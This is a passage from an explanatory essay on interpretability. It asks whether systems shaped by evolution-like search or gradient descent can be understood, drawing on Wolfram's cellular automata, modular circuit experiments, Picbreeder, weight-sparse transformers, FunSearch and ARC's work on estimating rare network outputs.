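| A 1 between two 0s becomes 2 | 1, 2, white | 2 | Kept |
| A 2 between two 0s becomes 1 | 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on | Endless | Discarded |
| A 0 with a 1 on its left and a 0 on its right becomes 2 | 1, 22, white | 2 | Kept |
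| A 2 with a 2 on its left and a 0 on its right stays 2 | 1, 22, 2, white | 3 | Kept |

The mutation that widened the pattern didn't make it last longer, but without that mutation the final one would have had no effect, because two 2s would never have been side by side. In Wolfram's own runs, too, neutral mutations accumulate for long periods before the lifetime jumps.

These first few steps are easy to follow. By the time Wolfram's runs reached lifetimes of 40 steps, the patterns were intricate and different in each run. He found no clear procedure in any of them like one an engineer might use to count to 40. When he rewarded longer lifetimes without setting a target, runs reached 107, 162 and 723 steps.

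### From cellular automata to neural networks

To get closer to a neural network, Wolfram assigned each cell one of two rules at each step. These choices correspond roughly to a network's weights, and a mutation switches one of them. In one run with a target of 30 steps, the search tried 1,705 mutations, of which 780 contributed to the final arrangement.

He also trained an arrangement on examples of a numerical function. The position of a single black cell in the top row represented the input, and the position of a single black cell in the bottom row represented the output. After 50,000 mutations, the outputs were close to the function's values. Other runs almost always succeeded too, and produced different arrangements that all looked random inside.

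Wolfram explains these results by computational irreducibility, his term for processes whose result nobody can find except by running them step by step. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Even very simple programs often behave irreducibly.
2. A search keeps a program for its score, whether or not anyone could follow how it works. Irreducible programs are so common that the search will usually end with one.
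3. The only full account of how an irreducible process reaches its result is the list of its steps.
4. We therefore can't expect a general explanation of what a trained system does.

He adds that if developers forced training to produce understandable systems, they would probably lose most of what makes machine learning successful.

### Testing the argument

Wolfram expects the evolved patterns to be irreducible, largely because they look complicated, but he doesn't prove it. Appearances can be wrong. The networks that multiply on a clock face seemed to use every frequency until researchers tried a more suitable transform. Irreducibility also depends on how the work needed to predict a process grows as it runs for longer, so a single pattern that dies after 40 steps can't establish it.

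Wolfram's results only partly support the claim that a search will usually end with an irreducible program. When the target was 50 steps, a few runs found simple solutions after a handful of mutations. An engineer can also build a simple solution by putting one cell with the second rule in the right place, but random mutation normally fails to find it. Wolfram also tried a search that tested every possible mutation at each step and made the best one, which is closer to gradient descent than random mutation is. From a uniform starting arrangement, this search reached a lifetime target by a route he calls very "mechanical". It got stuck on the numerical function, so it doesn't work on every target, but it shows that the choice of search can affect whether the solution to the same kind of target is readable.

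Some of the complexity may come from the search space rather than selection. Wolfram examined all of the roughly two billion two-colour rules in which a cell responds to two neighbours on each side. About 75 million of them gave patterns that eventually died. One that lasted 151 steps looked purpose-built, while one that lasted 308 seemed to die by coincidence. According to the Wolfram Institute essay, lifetimes over 100 steps require ornate patterns because these rules produce no other kind that lasts so long. If so, an engineer restricted to the same rules would also have to use an ornate pattern, so selection can't be the reason for it. Simplicity bias also works against Wolfram's argument somewhat, since random draws from many search spaces favour simple outcomes.

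The inference from irreducibility to a lack of explanation has a further problem, because a process can be irreducible for one question and easy to predict for another. In rule 30, a two-colour automaton that Wolfram has studied for decades, a cell turns black if exactly one of these is true:

- its left neighbour is black
- the cell itself or its right neighbour is black

Nobody has found a shortcut for predicting the colour of the middle cell a million steps after starting from a single black cell. But the pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step, so after 1,000 steps it is 2,001 cells wide. If each cell in the starting row is instead black with probability one half, every cell in every later row is also black with probability one half. Flipping the leftmost starting cell that can affect a later cell always flips the later cell too, so exactly half of the possible starting rows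 make it black.

Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets" where shortcuts exist, which he calls an important loophole. The smooth curves that developers see during training are one example. He doubts that these shortcuts will tell people what they want to know, but we can only find out case by case. In one case they did. Nanda and colleagues replaced most of the neurons in their addition network with trigonometric formulas that explain how the network adds.

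His models are also far smaller than trained networks, with 26 choices in a rule table compared with billions of weights. A larger system may have more room for a readable solution. When Wolfram used ordinary engineering to build an arrangement for a logical function, he could see how it worked, but it was considerably larger than the ones he evolved. The targets also differ, because addition has regularities that a mechanism can use, some of which gradient descent found, while lasting exactly 40 steps is an arbitrary target. His models therefore support the claim that selection can produce systems nobody can read, but they are weak evidence that it must always do so.

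### Fitting the world directly

In 2020 the neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein gave a different reason to expect selected systems to be hard to understand. They argued that evolution and training both fit a huge number of adjustable parts directly to a huge number of situations, producing systems that interpolate between cases they have met without following any simple rule. A scientist who tests such a system under a few controlled conditions may find a simple rule that describes its behaviour there and mistake that rule for the mechanism.

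Someone with a detailed enough record of past tides could predict many future ones by looking up similar days, without knowing that the Moon affects the tides. A person who saw only the predictions might assume they came from a theory of gravity.

Hasson and colleagues still allow a short explanation of a system in terms of the data, objective, learning rule and basic layout that produced it. Biologists explain organisms similarly when they appeal to natural selection. This kind of explanation is useful, but a developer can't use it to work out which part of a network to change.

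If a system only fills in between familiar cases, it should do badly outside their range. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples that fit this view. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers three times out of three, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. A network trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board using many local rules, each for particular positions, instead of the game's general rules.

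However, the view doesn't describe every network. Nanda and colleagues found a general method for addition in a network's weights, and some of Gatmiry and colleagues' networks sorted longer lists than any they had trained on. GPT-4 can count the chickens, ducks and geese, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it may use either a single procedure for adding or many separate ones that together cover more cases. The only way to find out which is to examine the network.

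### Changing goals and charging for connections

If opacity came from selection as such, changing the selection criterion shouldn't make much difference to it. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found that it can make a large difference. They evolved small electronic circuits, simulated on a computer, with four inputs: X, Y, Z and W. They used two goals:

- give a 1 if X differs from Y and Z differs from W
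- give a 1 if X differs from Y or Z differs from W

Both goals require the same two comparisons but combine them differently. When Kashtan and Alon kept one goal throughout, evolution produced tangled circuits that solved it. When they switched between the goals every 20 generations, the circuits became modular, with a separate part for each comparison and another to combine them. After each switch, a modular circuit could adapt with only a few mutations, because it could keep the comparisons. Switching between goals with nothing in common generally did not make the circuits modular.

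Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson evolved modular neural networks in 2013 without changing the goal. The networks took eight pixels as input and had to detect whether certain patterns appeared in both the left and the right half. The researchers selected some populations only for accuracy and others also for having fewer connections. Selecting for fewer connections made the networks much more modular, and many developed separate parts for the left and right halves. These networks solved the task at least as well as the others and adapted faster to new tasks.

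The divisions in a modular network help a researcher see which parts to study together, but someone still has to work out what each part does. These networks were also tiny, and a language model's tasks don't divide as neatly as left and right.

### The same picture from two searches

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw the same picture. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each image came from a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents of the next 15, whose networks had mutations and occasionally new connections. Users didn't need a target image, so someone who saw an egg turn into something like a teapot could continue from there.

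One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Its ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, and then developed something like a face. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the final network into regular layers without changing what it calculated. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. Its picture was practically identical to the evolved one.

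Each neuron responds to a position in the image, so the researchers could draw its response to every pixel as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides didn't match until the final layer, and the pictures from the intermediate layers were a disordered patchwork.

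Changing one weight at a time showed a similar contrast. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning. The trained network might have stored the same features in combinations of neurons, so Kumar and colleagues also changed many weights together in random directions. The Picbreeder skull still varied in orderly ways, but the trained network's skull did not. They found the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images.

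Picbreeder is a form of selection without design, so the skull is a counterexample to the claim that selection alone makes a system unreadable, though it doesn't show that evolution is better than gradient descent. In an earlier experiment, researchers used Picbreeder's algorithm to evolve networks toward fixed target images, and the networks were much more bloated than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that the fixed target is the problem. Picbreeder's users may also have favoured order without meaning to, since people tend to like symmetrical images. If so, they were partly selecting for readability.

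A single image is also a poor stand-in for a language model's training data. Learning that skulls are symmetrical does little for a network that has to draw only one, but it might help more if the network had to draw millions. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility, but also think more examples might produce a disordered network with a lower loss.

### Transformers with most of their weights removed

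Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make language models easier to understand by limiting their connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, holding everything outside the circuit at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model with the same overall loss. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance on its task dropped sharply.

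One task was to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit uses nine connections, and its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher could realistically check them all.

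Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, depending on whether it is nested inside another list. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realized that a longer list would dilute this signal and predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly. The model made this mistake even with all its other parts switched on, and so did dense models of similar ability.

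The main drawback is worse performance. At a fixed total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Larger models could have both smaller circuits and lower loss, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also report preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with components that translate between the two, so that the sparse model might help explain the dense one.

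The circuits also cover only tasks the researchers chose. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain single weights without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero, found where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text.

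To pass, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0040, restoring it only where the rule applies should lower the loss by at least 0.0030, while restoring it everywhere else should lower the loss by no more than 0.0010. A rule also couldn't apply to more than half of the text, which excluded rules that applied almost everywhere.

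About 15% of the non-zero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models passed the test reliably, as did about 10% in another group's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training therefore made a much larger share of weights readable, but the test still left most of them unexplained. A rule that passes describes only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight contributes.

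### Searching over programs

Searching over computer code instead of weights can also make the result more likely to be readable. In 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described FunSearch, in which a language model writes new versions of a short program, a computer runs and scores them, and the best ones become examples for the next round.

One of the mathematical problems given to FunSearch concerns lists of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three lists form a line if, at every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. The problem is to find as many lists as possible without any three forming a line. With lists of two digits, the maximum is 4 of the 9. With eight digits there are 6,561 lists, and the largest known collection without a line had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

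The search produced a function that gives each list a priority, and a fixed program then built the collection by adding lists in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. People could read the function. In a related problem, the researchers noticed from the code that the solution treated certain groups of positions symmetrically. They restricted the next search to solutions with this symmetry and got a better result. Nobody had foreseen the symmetry, but mathematicians could understand and use it once they saw the program.

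FunSearch keeps the variants that score well, as Wolfram's searches do, but its variants are short programs written by a language model trained on human code. They may still be hard to understand, since people write confusing programs too. The approach also requires problems that have short solutions and that a computer can score quickly. Nobody has found a short program that writes and reasons as well as a large language model, and perhaps none exists.

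### Explanations that only an algorithm can use

All these methods are meant to produce something a person can read. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes an alternative for when this is impossible. The Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, expects the structures in neural networks to be too complicated in general for people to understand fully. It proposes writing an explanation in a formal language for an algorithm to use. The explanation could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, provided the algorithm can use it to estimate how the network will behave.

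The Center is particularly interested in rare disasters. The usual way to estimate how often a model does something is to sample, which means running it on many random inputs and counting. This fails for events much rarer than one in the number of runs. Suppose a disaster happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing it would take about 10^18 runs. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, about three million runs are enough to estimate each probability separately, and multiplying them gives 10^−18.

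The matching sampling principle is the Center's conjecture that a suitable explanation always exists. In simplified form, for any type of network there is an estimating algorithm, and for any setting of the weights there is an explanation, no longer than roughly the weights themselves, such that the algorithm satisfies:

average squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

The algorithm is allowed about as much time as running the network 1/ε² times. With ε = 0.01, that is the time of 10,000 runs, and the algorithm must be at least as accurate as the average of 10,000 samples. To prevent the explanation from just stating the answer, the full version requires estimates that are accurate on average across many randomly chosen questions about the network.

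The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", meaning it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose it checks 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. Sampling would suggest that the output is usually 1. A mechanistic algorithm can't extend this pattern to other inputs unless the explanation gives a structural reason. The Center doesn't yet have a formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't a precise mathematical statement.

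The principle is compatible with a good deal of irreducibility. Wolfram's argument is about whether anyone can predict a process faster than it runs, but under the principle the algorithm can take as long as sampling would. The Center hopes to do much better than sampling on trained networks, though, because they have so much structure.

So far it has succeeded with networks that haven't been trained. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple layered networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Without running the network, their method uses the average activity in one layer, how much the activity varies and how the neurons vary together to calculate the same figures for the next layer.

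For example, suppose a neuron's weighted input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero. Calculus gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a deep network, the inputs to later layers don't follow an exact bell curve, so the method also has to track the most important departures from it.

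Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers only certain activation functions, but they also tested the method on networks with the standard ReLU function and 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four, it was 10 to 100 times smaller, but with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The current software also often takes longer to run than sampling.

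The advantage was larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%. At such low probabilities, 5,695 samples give a worse estimate than guessing zero. The researchers also used the method to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

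It is still a conjecture that any of this will work for trained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, because every network starts with random weights. The next step would be to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. The current method tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, and training can make more complicated ones important. By the end of 2025, the Center had made progress on networks in which only the second of two layers is trained, but had not solved that case. The Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that the programme also needs a way to handle real inputs, such as messages to ChatGPT, which don't follow a known formula.

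Wu and colleagues call the general conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone with the training history of two chess-playing networks could estimate how often one beats the other without having them play. They also suggest testing the conjecture on simpler problems, including the average behaviour of cellular automata. For rule 30 and random starting rows, the flipping argument gives the exact average colour of a cell. Most automata lack the property this argument relies on, and it is an open question whether an algorithm could always use their structure to match sampling.
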